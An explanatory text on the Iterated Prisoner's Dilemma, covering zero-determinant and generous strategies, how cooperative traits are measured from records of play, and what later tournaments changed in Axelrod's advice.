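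### Generosity as a relation between scores

A player who is generous in Bendor and colleagues' sense, cooperating more than its partner, always scores less than its partner. By a formula of Akin's, the difference between two players' average scores is T − S, or 5 points, times the difference between their rates of cooperation. If one player cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds and the other in 70 per cent, the first scores half a point less per round.

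In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can control this relation between the scores. Some memory-one strategies, which they called *zero-determinant strategies*, force the two players' long-run average scores to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. The equation doesn't fix either score, but once one is known, the other can be calculated from it.

The strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) is an example. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After the other player defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it had also defected. The next table compares each outcome with the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation.

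| Last round (own move first) | Own points minus 3 | Other's points minus 3 | Half the first difference minus the second | Chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if the last move was C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | −3 | +2 | −3.5 | −7/8 |
| DC | +2 | −3 | +4 | 1 |
| DD | −2 | −2 | +1 | 1/4 |

The last column gives the expected change in the player's own chance of cooperating from one round to the next. These changes must average zero over a long match, because the chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever. In every row, the last column is a quarter of the column before it, so the earlier column must average zero too. Therefore, whatever strategy the other player uses, their average shortfall from 3 points is half the player's own.

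| Opponent | Strategy's average | Opponent's average | Strategy's shortfall | Opponent's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.78 | 1.89 | 2.22 | 1.11 |
| Moves at random | 2.12 | 2.56 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Defects every other round | 2.38 | 2.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Always cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such a strategy generous because its user loses more than the opponent does from any departure from mutual cooperation. They use χ for the ratio of the opponent's shortfall to the generous player's, which is 1/2 in the example. At χ = 1 the two shortfalls are equal, as they are when one player uses TFT. At χ = 0 the opponent gets 3 points a round whatever it does, so it loses nothing by defecting.

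| χ | Chance of cooperating after CD | Chance of cooperating after DD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (TFT) | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All the strategies in this table return cooperation with certainty, and the ceiling of one third appears again in the last row. But a strategy can be more generous in the sense of ignoring more defections without being more generous in its effect on the scores. The strategy (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8) halves every number in the last column of the earlier calculation, so it enforces the same relation between the scores as (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). It ignores more than half of the defections it meets while cooperating, whereas the other strategy ignores one in eight, but it is also slower to resume cooperation, which offsets the difference.

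*Extortionate* strategies take as their baseline the 1 point that each player gets from mutual defection, and guarantee their user a larger share of anything the players earn above it. With the standard payoffs, (7/9, 0, 2/3, 0) forces its user's gain over 1 point to be twice the opponent's. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 3.5 points and the cooperator averages 2.25. The cooperator cannot do better by defecting, because that would lower the extortioner's score, and the two scores rise and fall together. An opponent who keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully with a player who exploits it, though a human opponent may refuse to.

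### When generous strategies prevail

An extortioner outscores a generous player when they meet. If the extortioner uses (7/9, 0, 2/3, 0) and the generous player uses (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), each strategy enforces a relation between their scores, and together the two relations fix the scores at 2.33 points for the extortioner and 1.67 for the other. In a population, however, players also meet others using the same strategy. The table gives the row strategy's average score against each opponent.

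| | Against always defect | Against the extortioner | Against the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Generous strategy | 0.78 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

Two extortioners get only 1 point each, because each can have twice the other's gain only if both gains are zero. A single generous player in a large population of extortioners scores more than they do, while a single extortioner among generous players scores less than they do.

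Stewart and Plotkin (2012) made this point in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commentary on Press and Dyson's discovery. They reran Axelrod's tournament with zero-determinant strategies added. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), the most generous of these had the highest total scores.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) similarly concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge. The table suggests how extortion can help. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. The generous strategy needs more than a sixth of the population to spread among defectors, but it can spread among extortioners from any starting share. Extortioners can thus make it easier for cooperation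 to spread, much as near-TFT did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation.

Stewart and Plotkin's 2013 paper asks how generous a strategy can be and still hold its place in a population of N players. They call a strategy *robust* if selection never favours its replacement, meaning that a single newcomer with any other strategy has no more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. A newcomer that scores exactly as well as everyone else has that chance by luck alone. They assumed weak selection, under which higher scores make a player only slightly more likely to be copied, and proved that a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if

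χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

A generous player's shortfall can be at most 1.25 times its opponent's in a population of three, 1.73 times in a population of ten and 1.97 times in a population of a hundred. The limit approaches 2 as the population grows, so the example with χ = 1/2 is slightly too generous for any finite population. Newcomers cannot get around the limit by remembering more rounds, because the proof requires only that two copies of the newcomer earn no more than R each.

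The same analysis shows that, in any population of more than two players, at least one robust generous strategy can replace any given zero-determinant strategy that does not sustain full cooperation with its own kind, with selection favouring the change. Stewart and Plotkin confirmed this by simulating 1,000 populations of 100 players, using the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. The populations all started with an extortionate strategy but on average moved to generosity.

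Letting newcomers use any memory-one strategy is a harder test, because the winners must also survive competition from outside the zero-determinant family. Stewart and Plotkin drew new strategies at random and ran each simulation until ten million of them had taken over the population, one after another. Except when the population was very small, it spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Selection therefore strongly favours these strategies, but they make up such a tiny part of the range of possibilities that the population may still spend most of its time elsewhere.

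In very small populations, by contrast, extortioners were common and generous strategies almost absent. With only a few players, lowering an opponent's score is nearly as useful as raising one's own, and a generous player raises the opponent's score instead. In their summary of later research, Murase and Baek similarly report that partners do well when both the population and the benefit of cooperation are large, and rivals do well when either is small.

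Stewart and Plotkin also tested generous strategies against the best-known older ones in populations of 2 to 1,000. The most successful strategy depended on the population size, the rate at which new strategies appeared and the other strategies available. Win-stay, lose-shift was often among the best, but generous strategies could outperform it when new strategies appeared frequently.

How often new strategies appear may matter even more than the exact degree of generosity. When new strategies are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and reactive strategies such as GTFT need an even higher ratio. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that, in simulations of both kinds of strategy, cooperation reached high levels when new strategies appeared at an intermediate rate, even if the benefit was barely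 greater than the cost.

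## How the properties are measured from a record of play

GTFT's rule includes its generosity, g. People and language models play without a written rule, so researchers have to estimate these properties from the record of play.

Even when a strategy's code is available, its moves can give different information. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, use both for 195 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. They use the code to determine whether a strategy makes random choices, how many past rounds it uses and whether it uses the length of the match. They then use the moves to calculate how often it cooperates, overall and after each outcome. BackStabber, one of these strategies, defects in the last two rounds if it knows how long the match will be. If the match ends at random, BackStabber can't know the length, so these planned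 defections don't appear in its moves.

A record of play cannot prove that a strategy is nice, because a nice strategy never defects first in any possible match and a record covers only some of them. A single first defection is enough to prove that a strategy is not nice. HARRINGTON, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, was not nice, but it would have seemed so to anyone who watched only the first 36 rounds of its matches.

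### Cooperation after each outcome

In the following ten-round match, TFT plays an opponent who defects three times. TFT's move comes first in each outcome.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Outcome | CC | CC | CD | DC | CC | CD | DD | DC | CC | CC |

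In their 1965 book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described players by four conditional propensities to cooperate. Each is the fraction of times a player cooperated in the round after a given outcome. The last round's outcome is excluded because no move follows it. John Santa Barbara used the same four names in his 1972 doctoral thesis, which compared players who came to cooperate with players who did not.

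| Outcome | Propensity to cooperate next | TFT in this match |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Trustworthiness | 4 of 4 |
| CD | Forgiveness | 0 of 2 |
| DC | Repentance | 2 of 2 |
| DD | Trust | 0 of 1 |

Axelrod-Python reports the same four rates as "CC to C", "CD to C", "DC to C" and "DD to C". It also gives the share of rounds that ended in each outcome and how often the strategy cooperated in the first round.

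TFT is completely unforgiving by Rapoport and Chammah's measure but completely forgiving by that of Glynatsi and colleagues, who define forgiveness as the ability to cooperate after DC. Later in the same paper, however, they describe the rate of cooperation after CD as the tendency to forgive. The CD rate measures generosity. The DC rate measures forgiveness if the player defected to punish the opponent, and repentance if the player defected without provocation. TFT reaches DC only by punishing or by mistake.

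PSO Gambler Mem1, a strategy tuned by an optimisation algorithm, has the opposite profile. In a sample set of results from Glynatsi and colleagues, it cooperates 51 per cent of the time after rounds in which it cooperated and its opponent defected (CD), but never after rounds in which it defected and its opponent cooperated (DC).

Some researchers group outcomes by the opponent's last move alone. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* uses "forgiveness" for q, the chance of cooperating after the opponent defects. It also subtracts q from p, the chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperates, to measure how strongly a player responds to the opponent. TFT has p = 6/6 and q = 0/3 in the match above, so the difference is 1, the largest possible.

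Combining CD and DD into a single rate, q, loses information about strategies that respond to their own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift stops cooperating only after CD and resumes only after DD, so these two outcomes alternate. Over a long match without errors, its q is therefore about 1/2 against any opponent who keeps defecting from time to time. A player who tosses a coin also has a q of about 1/2, but cooperates about half the time after either outcome, while win-stay, lose-shift never cooperates after CD and always does after DD.

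### Traits counted from events

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, score players on five traits. N is the number of rounds.

| Trait | Formula | TFT in this match |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the player is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Forgiving | Forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties) | 0, 2/3 or 1 |
| Retaliatory | Reactions / provocations | 3/3 |
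| Troublemaking | Uncalled defections / occasions to provoke | 0/6 |
| Emulative | Moves copying the opponent's last move / (N − 1) | 9/9 |

A defection is *uncalled* if it follows the other player's cooperation or opens the match. An uncalled defection by the opponent is a *provocation*, and the player reacts by defecting in the next round. All three of the opponent's defections here are provocations, including the one in round 7, which followed TFT's cooperation in round 6. The player has an *occasion to provoke* whenever the opponent cooperated in the previous round. A *penalty* occurs when the opponent returns to cooperating after a defection but the player keeps defecting.

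TFT's forgiving score could be 0, 2/3 or 1 because the definition does not specify what counts as forgiving a defection. If the player must cooperate in the next round, TFT forgives none of the three defections and scores 0. If the player may punish first and then return to cooperation, TFT does so twice and scores 2/3, or 1 if its second return counts as forgiving the defections in both rounds 6 and 7. Fontana and colleagues give TFT as an example of a forgiving strategy, so a score of 0 would contradict their description.

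The troublemaking formula can give a score above 1, which is a smaller problem. An opening defection counts in the numerator but not the denominator, because no earlier round provided an occasion for it. Over 100 rounds against an unconditional cooperator, always defect would make 100 uncalled-for defections on 99 occasions and score about 1.01.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses three rates: niceness, forgivingness and retaliation. Forgivingness is the share of the opponent's defections that the player follows immediately with cooperation. Retaliation measures how often the player responds with an immediate defection instead. If both rates use the same denominator, they add up to 1, so each can be calculated from the other. TFT would then score 0 for forgivingness and 1 for retaliation.

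Singh and colleagues count initial cooperation and uncalled-for defections, among other events, but do not explain how they combine the two to measure niceness. Initial cooperation alone would be a weak test of niceness. In Glynatsi and colleagues' sample results, the strategy EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 cooperated in the first round of every match but defected about 16 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation.

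*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measures forgiveness only after the opponent has defected and then cooperated. The opponent returned to cooperation in rounds 4 and 8, and TFT responded by cooperating in rounds 5 and 9.

| Source | What counts as forgiveness | TFT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara | Cooperating after CD | 0/2 |
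| Singh and colleagues | Cooperating after any defection by the opponent | 0/3 |
| Glynatsi and colleagues | Cooperating after DC | 2/2 |
| *Identifying Cooperative Personalities* | Cooperating after the opponent defects and then cooperates | 2/2 |

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities* also measures how often a player cooperates when its opponent defects, but only against an opponent who always defects, and calls this rate exploitability. Singh and colleagues would count the same moves as forgiveness. Cooperating after a defection might end a feud with some opponents, but it gains nothing from one who never cooperates.

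### Ratings that compare players

The *good-partner rating*, which Singh and colleagues also use, is the share of matches in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner. In the example, TFT and its partner both cooperated seven times, so each counts as a good partner. When there are no errors, TFT always gets a perfect rating because it never defects more often than its partner. But two unconditional defectors also count as good partners to each other, since neither cooperates less than the other.

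The *Eigenjesus* and *Eigenmoses* ratings take account of whom a player cooperates with. Eigenjesus gives more weight to cooperation with players who are themselves cooperative. This sounds circular, because each rating depends on the others, but solving for all of them together removes the difficulty. If c(i, j) is the share of rounds in which player i cooperates with player j, the ratings v satisfy

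λv(i) = c(i, 1)v(1) + c(i, 2)v(2) + …

for every player, where λ is the same number throughout. The list of ratings is an eigenvector of the table of cooperation rates, which explains the "eigen" in the names.

A player's eigenmoses rating rises when it cooperates with cooperators and when it defects against defectors. The calculation replaces each cooperation rate c with 2c − 1, so complete cooperation counts as 1 and complete defection as −1. A player therefore lowers its own rating by cooperating with a player whose rating is negative. The next table gives both ratings for three strategies in long matches against each other and copies of themselves.

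| | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | −1 |

Only the proportions within each column matter. Eigenjesus gives always-cooperate and TFT the same rating, because cooperating with a player rated zero adds nothing. Eigenmoses rates TFT twice as high as always-cooperate, because TFT refuses to cooperate with the defector. Which rating is better depends on whether punishing defectors deserves credit, so neither is a neutral measure of cooperativeness.

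Glynatsi and colleagues also compare a player's four conditional rates with those of the closest zero-determinant strategy and add up the squared differences. A sum of 0 means the player behaves like a zero-determinant strategy, and they treat a sum of 1 as a complete absence of extortion. But TFT is itself a zero-determinant strategy, so a low sum alone doesn't show that a player exploits its opponents.

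### Fitting known strategies to the moves

Researchers can ask which known strategies best explain the moves, rather than score each trait separately. In *strategy frequency estimation*, they list candidate strategies, assume that players occasionally depart from their strategies by mistake, and find the mixture of candidates that makes the observed records most likely.

The table shows what several strategies would do against the opponent from the example, and how likely each is to produce TFT's ten moves if every move has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong.

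| Strategy | Moves against CCDCCDDCCC | Differences from TFT's moves | Probability of TFT's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | CCCDCCDDCC | 0 | 0.60 |
| Contrite TFT | CCCDCCDDCC | 0 | 0.60 |
| Suspicious TFT | DCCDCCDDCC | 1 | 0.03 |
| Tit for two tats | CCCCCCCDCC | 2 | 0.002 |
| Always cooperate | CCCCCCCCCC | 3 | 0.00009 |
| Grim trigger | CCCDDDDDDD | 4 | 0.000005 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CCCDDDCDDD | 5 | 0.0000002 |

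With a slip rate ε, a strategy that differs from the record in m of n rounds has the likelihood

L = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ εᵐ.

For a group of players, let φₖ be the share who use strategy k, and Lᵢₖ the likelihood of player i's record under that strategy. The method chooses the shares and the slip rate that maximise

Σᵢ log(Σₖ φₖLᵢₖ).

The inner sum allows for not knowing which strategy player i uses. The outer sum combines the evidence from all the players.

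When an opponent never defects, strategies such as always cooperate, TFT, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all cooperate throughout, so their likelihoods are the same. Suppose TFT and grim trigger are the only candidates for ten players. Seven players' records fit both equally well, two fit only TFT and one fits only grim trigger. The seven ambiguous records have no effect on the estimated shares, so the best estimate, that two thirds of the group use TFT, depends on only three players.

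TFT and contrite TFT give identical moves in the table because the player never makes a mistake. GTFT is also hard to rule out. With g = 0.1 and no mistakes, it would punish all three defections, and so produce the same record as TFT, with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

The result also depends on which strategies are candidates. Fontana and colleagues include always cooperate, always defect, two kinds of random player, TFT, suspicious TFT, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. They chose these strategies because they account for more than 75 per cent of the samples in earlier experiments with people. They omit tit for two tats and GTFT. Against the example opponent, a tit for two tats player's moves would differ from those of always cooperate in one round and from those of TFT in two. The method would therefore favor always cooperate, even though the player retaliates against repeated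 defection.

In the formula above, the shares of all the listed strategies add up to 1. Fontana and colleagues instead report an average score between 0 and 1 for each strategy. These scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 for grim trigger does not mean that 80 per cent of players use it.

### How opponents and errors distort the scores

A hostile opponent makes other players look nice. Suppose a player defects at random in one round out of ten, regardless of what the opponent does. If the opponent defects with probability d in each round, the chance that it defects before the player does is

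0.9d / (0.1 + 0.9d).

The following results are for 100-round matches, and count a player as nice only if the opponent defects strictly first or nobody defects.

| Opponent's chance of defecting each round | Matches in which the player appears nice |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 1 | 90% |

The player behaves the same way in every row. An opponent who usually defects will probably do so early in the match, which leaves the player few chances to defect first. A niceness score from such matches is therefore weak evidence of how the player would treat someone who cooperates.

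How simultaneous first defections are counted can matter just as much. A player who tosses a coin every round, facing an opponent who defects 90 per cent of the time, appears nice in 47 per cent of matches if these count against it and in 95 per cent if they do not. Fontana and colleagues make such effects easier to see by reporting the traits separately for each level of opponent hostility and comparing them with a random player's scores.

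Some rates cannot be calculated for some matches because the situations they depend on never arise. Two nice players who make no mistakes only produce CC, so their record doesn't show how either would respond to CD, DC or DD. Against an opponent who always defects, CC and DC never occur. Fontana and colleagues leave out some trait and strategy scores against the most extreme opponents for this reason. Entering 0 for a missing forgiveness rate would make a player look unforgiving when they had no chance to forgive.

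For strategies with longer memories, even a well-defined rate can vary with the opponent. Tit for two tats always cooperates after CD if its opponent never defects twice in a row. Against always defect, it cooperates after the first CD and defects after the second, so its rate is 1/2. Its rule is deterministic, but a reader who saw only the second rate could easily mistake it for a strategy that ignores half of all defections at random.

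Accidental defections can lower the measured niceness of nice players. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, each of two TFT players will be the first to defect in about 43 per cent of their 100-round matches. An all-or-nothing niceness score would therefore average about 0.57, although neither player ever means to defect first.

Errors also change the conditional rates. If a player intends to cooperate with probability p after some outcome, and its move flips with probability ε, the observed rate will be

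ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With 5 per cent errors, TFT appears to cooperate after 5 per cent of defections and GTFT with g = 0.1 after 14 per cent. An analyst who knows the error rate can solve the formula for p. Without the error rate, the analyst cannot distinguish a TFT player with 5 per cent errors from a player who makes no errors but intentionally cooperates 95 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5 per cent after defection.

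Correcting the average doesn't help with contrite TFT, because its response to a defection depends on which player caused the problem. When one of two contrite players defects by mistake, the other retaliates after CD, and the player who made the mistake then cooperates after CD. With rare errors, each player's CD to C rate is therefore about 1/2, above GTFT's limit of 1/3, even though contrite TFT lets no deliberate defection pass. Looking back one more round separates the two cases, because contrite TFT defects after CC followed by CD but cooperates after DC followed by CD.

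When players can misperceive each other's moves, researchers need to record what each player saw as well as what each player did. If A cooperates but B sees a defection and retaliates, B's retaliation looks like an unprovoked defection in a record of only the actual moves.

Players may also change their behavior as they learn, and an average over the whole match can hide a move from constant defection to steady cooperation. For each player, Santa Barbara separated the period before behavior settled from the later, stable play. It divided the earlier period into fifths and reported each one separately, so readers could see whether a propensity changed during learning.

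### Choosing opponents that reveal each property

Because each property concerns a response to particular events, a good test has to produce those events.

| Property | What the opponent should do | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Niceness | Always cooperate, in a long match | Any defection by the player |
| Provocability | Cooperate, defect once, and later defect twice in a row | Whether the player retaliates, and how soon |
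| Forgiveness | Return to cooperation after a defection and keep cooperating | Whether the player stops punishing |
| Generosity | Defect occasionally and unpredictably while the player is cooperating | The share of defections that go unpunished |
| Contrition | Punish a mistake that the experimenter has caused | Whether the player accepts punishment without retaliating |

The forgiveness test needs a second version in which the opponent keeps defecting for a while after being punished. Win-stay, lose-shift resumes cooperation only after mutual defection, so the standard test alone would not distinguish it from grim trigger.

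Generosity usually takes the most data to detect. Three punished defections do little to distinguish TFT from a player who lets one in ten pass. An experimenter needs 29 defections to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a player leave at least one unpunished, and eight if the player lets one in three pass (g = 1/3). Estimating g accurately takes many more defections.

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities* tests troublemaking against an unconditional cooperator and exploitability against an unconditional defector. It tests forgiveness and retaliation against random opponents that defect 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. These opponents defect and return to cooperation many times without the experimenter having to plan a sequence.

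A random opponent's future moves do not depend on how the player treats it. If the opponent cooperates with probability α, the player expects 3α points per round for cooperating and 1 + 4α for defecting, so defecting is always an expected 1 + α points better. A player that recognises this and stops cooperating may get a low forgiveness score even if it would readily restore cooperation with an opponent that responded to its moves.

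A tit-for-tat (TFT) opponent responds to the player's moves but never defects first, so it cannot by itself test the player's provocability or generosity. An experimenter can instead program the opponent to play TFT except for a few defections at randomly chosen times. If the player punishes one of these defections, the opponent can either accept the punishment by cooperating or retaliate by defecting again. Comparing the two cases shows whether the player restores cooperation only when the opponent accepts the punishment.

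## Larger tournaments and what they change in Axelrod's advice

Axelrod based his advice on 76 submitted programs, one set of payoffs and one rule for picking the winner. Later researchers changed all three, and used rates like those in the previous section to study which traits are associated with success among hundreds of strategies. TFT rarely won their tournaments, but some of Axelrod's advice held up better.

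### Other rules for the first tournament

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reused the scores from the first tournament in a new format. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the top scorer in each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible draws, TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 per cent of cases, but it won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI won 30 per cent and STEIN AND RAPOPORT 25 per cent. The new format hurt TFT, but the eight nice entries together still won 99.7 per cent of the tournaments.

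The finals were often very close. When TFT, NYDEGGER and TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI meet, TFT and NYDEGGER score 1,795 points each and TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI scores 1,796. TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI's scores fit a program that cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. Against TFT, such a program earns 594 + 5 + 1 = 600 points, the same as for steady cooperation, while TFT gets 594 + 0 + 1 = 595. STEIN AND RAPOPORT's scores follow the same pattern. This trick works only if the last round is known, and in the second tournament it was not. The re-analysis is better evidence about where TFT's original lead came from. TFT had gained it against programs that were not nice, and these took only 15 per cent of the places in the finals.

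Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports leagues do. TFT came last, since it can never outscore its opponent in a match. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.10 in the first tournament, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.45 among the 223 programs in a 2004 competition. They consider match wins an equally reasonable criterion. But this criterion removes the dilemma, because always defect never loses a match and a player who cares only about wins has no reason to value mutual cooperation.

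Their doubts about the payoffs are harder to dismiss, although they did not test them. If T were 200, R 1, P −1 and S −200, one unreturned defection would cancel 200 rounds of cooperation, and they conjecture that TFT might not win. They cite simulations by Kretz (2011) in which different payoffs produced different winners. But Mathieu and Delahaye got almost the same ranking of 66 strategies after changing T, R, P and S from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 2, 1, 0 and 0. With those payoffs, a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector, and taking turns defecting earns as many points as steady cooperation. This makes the game a borderline prisoner's dilemma, so the test is weak evidence about payoffs as extreme as those in the conjecture.

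### Programs that recognised their teammates

To mark twenty years since Axelrod's work, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised new competitions in 2004 and 2005 and let entrants submit several programs each. A group at the University of Southampton submitted 112 of the 223 programs in 2004, as four teams of 28. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), the group explains how a team works:

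1. Each program opens with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent does. The team's leader uses one sequence and the ordinary members another.
2. Ordinary members who recognise each other cooperate for the rest of the match.
3. A member who recognises the leader keeps cooperating while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points a round and the member gets nothing.
4. Members defect against everyone else, which holds down the scores of the leader's rivals.
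5. The leader plays TFT against outsiders.

Noise can flip moves in the opening sequence, so the Southampton group used error-correcting codes from communications engineering. In 2004 they used a seven-move opening that a teammate could still recognize if noise had flipped one move.

Slany and Kienreich give the scores for the league without noise in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton programs took the first three places, the best scoring 117,057 points. Grim trigger came fourth with 100,611. More than half of its opponents were Southampton programs, most of which defected against outsiders to the end. Grim trigger lost few points to them because it stopped cooperating after one defection. Slany and Kienreich's own Omega TFT, which adds ways of ending feuds to TFT, lost points trying to restore cooperation and came fifth with 100,604. Grim trigger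 had also played 0.92 per cent more rounds, and Slany and Kienreich calculate that Omega TFT would have finished ahead had they played the same number.

The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), quotes a team member saying that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". Yet the winning leader played TFT against outsiders. Rogers and colleagues tested a leader and four members alongside eighteen well-known strategies, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.10 for ordinary TFT. Even the members who sacrificed themselves averaged about 2.29, more than any outsider, because they could cooperate with each other without reacting to accidental defections.

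The result has little bearing on how one player should treat a stranger, because the leader's extra points came from programs that gave up their own chance of winning. A larger team can give its leader more points. Slany and Kienreich had prepared a team of over 10,000 programs, but the organisers admitted only one of them. The pair calculated that a hundred more helpers would have put their own leader first.

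### Training and searching for better strategies

Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs by hand. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead had a computer adjust strategies to score more points against a large collection of opponents. In most cases they used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring versions in each generation and makes altered copies of them. They then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches and repeated it 50,000 times. They excluded any strategy that used the length of the match.

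Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and TFT did not win once in the 50,000 runs. The best, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, chooses each move from a table of 64 responses, based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Other trained strategies used small neural networks or finite-state machines, which change internal state in response to the opponent's moves.

Harper and colleagues report that the top performers never defected first. They cooperated with other strong strategies, punished defectors quickly and exploited weaker strategies. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 sometimes defects after a round of mutual cooperation, but this is compatible with niceness if it does so only when the opponent defected earlier in the match. Its table could include such a rule because the strategy keeps a record of the opponent's first two moves throughout.

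The trained memory-one strategy PSO Gambler Mem1, which came tenth, has the probabilities (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). If it cooperates and the other player defects, it cooperates again about half the time. If it defects and the other player cooperates, it always defects again, and after mutual defection it cooperates only 12% of the time. It is therefore nice and generous but unforgiving. This combination is safe by Akin's conditions, because 0.52 is below both 1 − 2(0)/3 = 1 and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

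These strategies had an advantage because they had trained against many of the opponents they later met. The tournament shows that complex strategies can outscore simple ones in a familiar field, contrary to Axelrod's warning about cleverness, but it is a weaker test of how they would do against unfamiliar opponents. As in the earlier analysis, points and match wins ranked the strategies differently. Always defect won about 162 of its 175 matches but did not reach the top fifteen on points, while EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won about 48.

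Mathieu and Delahaye generated every deterministic strategy with a given memory instead of choosing opponents by hand. They made all the strategies compete, first in a tournament and then over simulated generations. For example, a strategy based on its own last move and the opponent's last two needs two opening moves and a response to each of eight histories, so there are 2² × 2⁸ = 1,024 such strategies.

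Mathieu and Delahaye based a simpler rule on the winner of this class. The rule, known as Spiteful TFT in Axelrod-Python, plays TFT until the opponent defects twice in a row, then defects forever. When they added it to the 1,024 strategies, it came first, while TFT came 13th. In a field of 5,021 strategies, including random samples of those with memories of up to five rounds, Spiteful TFT and two similarly severe rules took the first three places, and Gradual came fourth. Mathieu and Delahaye concluded that TFT is not severe enough and that grim trigger is slightly too severe.

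Entering every strategy in a class introduces its own bias, because most of them are arbitrary rules that no one would design, and many never respond sensibly to cooperation or punishment. Letting the populations evolve reduces this bias, since weak strategies soon disappear, but they still influence which others survive the early generations. The competitions also had no noise, so players never had to recover from an accident.

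### Thousands of random line-ups

Glynatsi and colleagues tried to make the result independent of any single set of strategies. For each of about 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from their collection of 195. Each set played four tournaments: one of fixed length, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. This made about 45,600 tournaments. They also randomly chose the number of rounds, the noise level and the probability of a match ending.

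To compare results from tournaments of different sizes, they used a normalised rank, r = R/(N − 1), where N is the number of entrants and R is the number that finished ahead of the strategy. The winner gets 0 and the last strategy gets 1, so finishing 11th out of 101 gives 0.1. They judged each strategy by its median normalised rank over all its tournaments.

When noise levels are drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1, players often do the opposite of what they intend. The main analysis therefore includes only tournaments with noise levels and ending probabilities of at most 0.1, which leaves fewer than 14,000.

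| Format | Tournaments used | Best strategies and their median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | About 11,400 | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007), Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) |
| Fixed length with noise | 1,150 | DBS (0), Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) |
| Random ending | 1,134 | Evolved FSM 16 (0), Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) |
| Random ending with noise | 117 | Raider (0.022), MEM2 (0.037) |

The strategies with "Evolved" in their names were trained. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed DBS to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. A median of 0 means that a strategy won at least half its tournaments. Only Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, a finite-state machine trained with noise, made the top five in every format. Neither TFT nor GTFT made the top fifteen in any format.

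Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice as follows:

- Be nice when there is no noise or when matches are long.
- Be provocable in short matches and generous when there is noise.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the environment, including the other players' average level of cooperation.

### Testing the new advice

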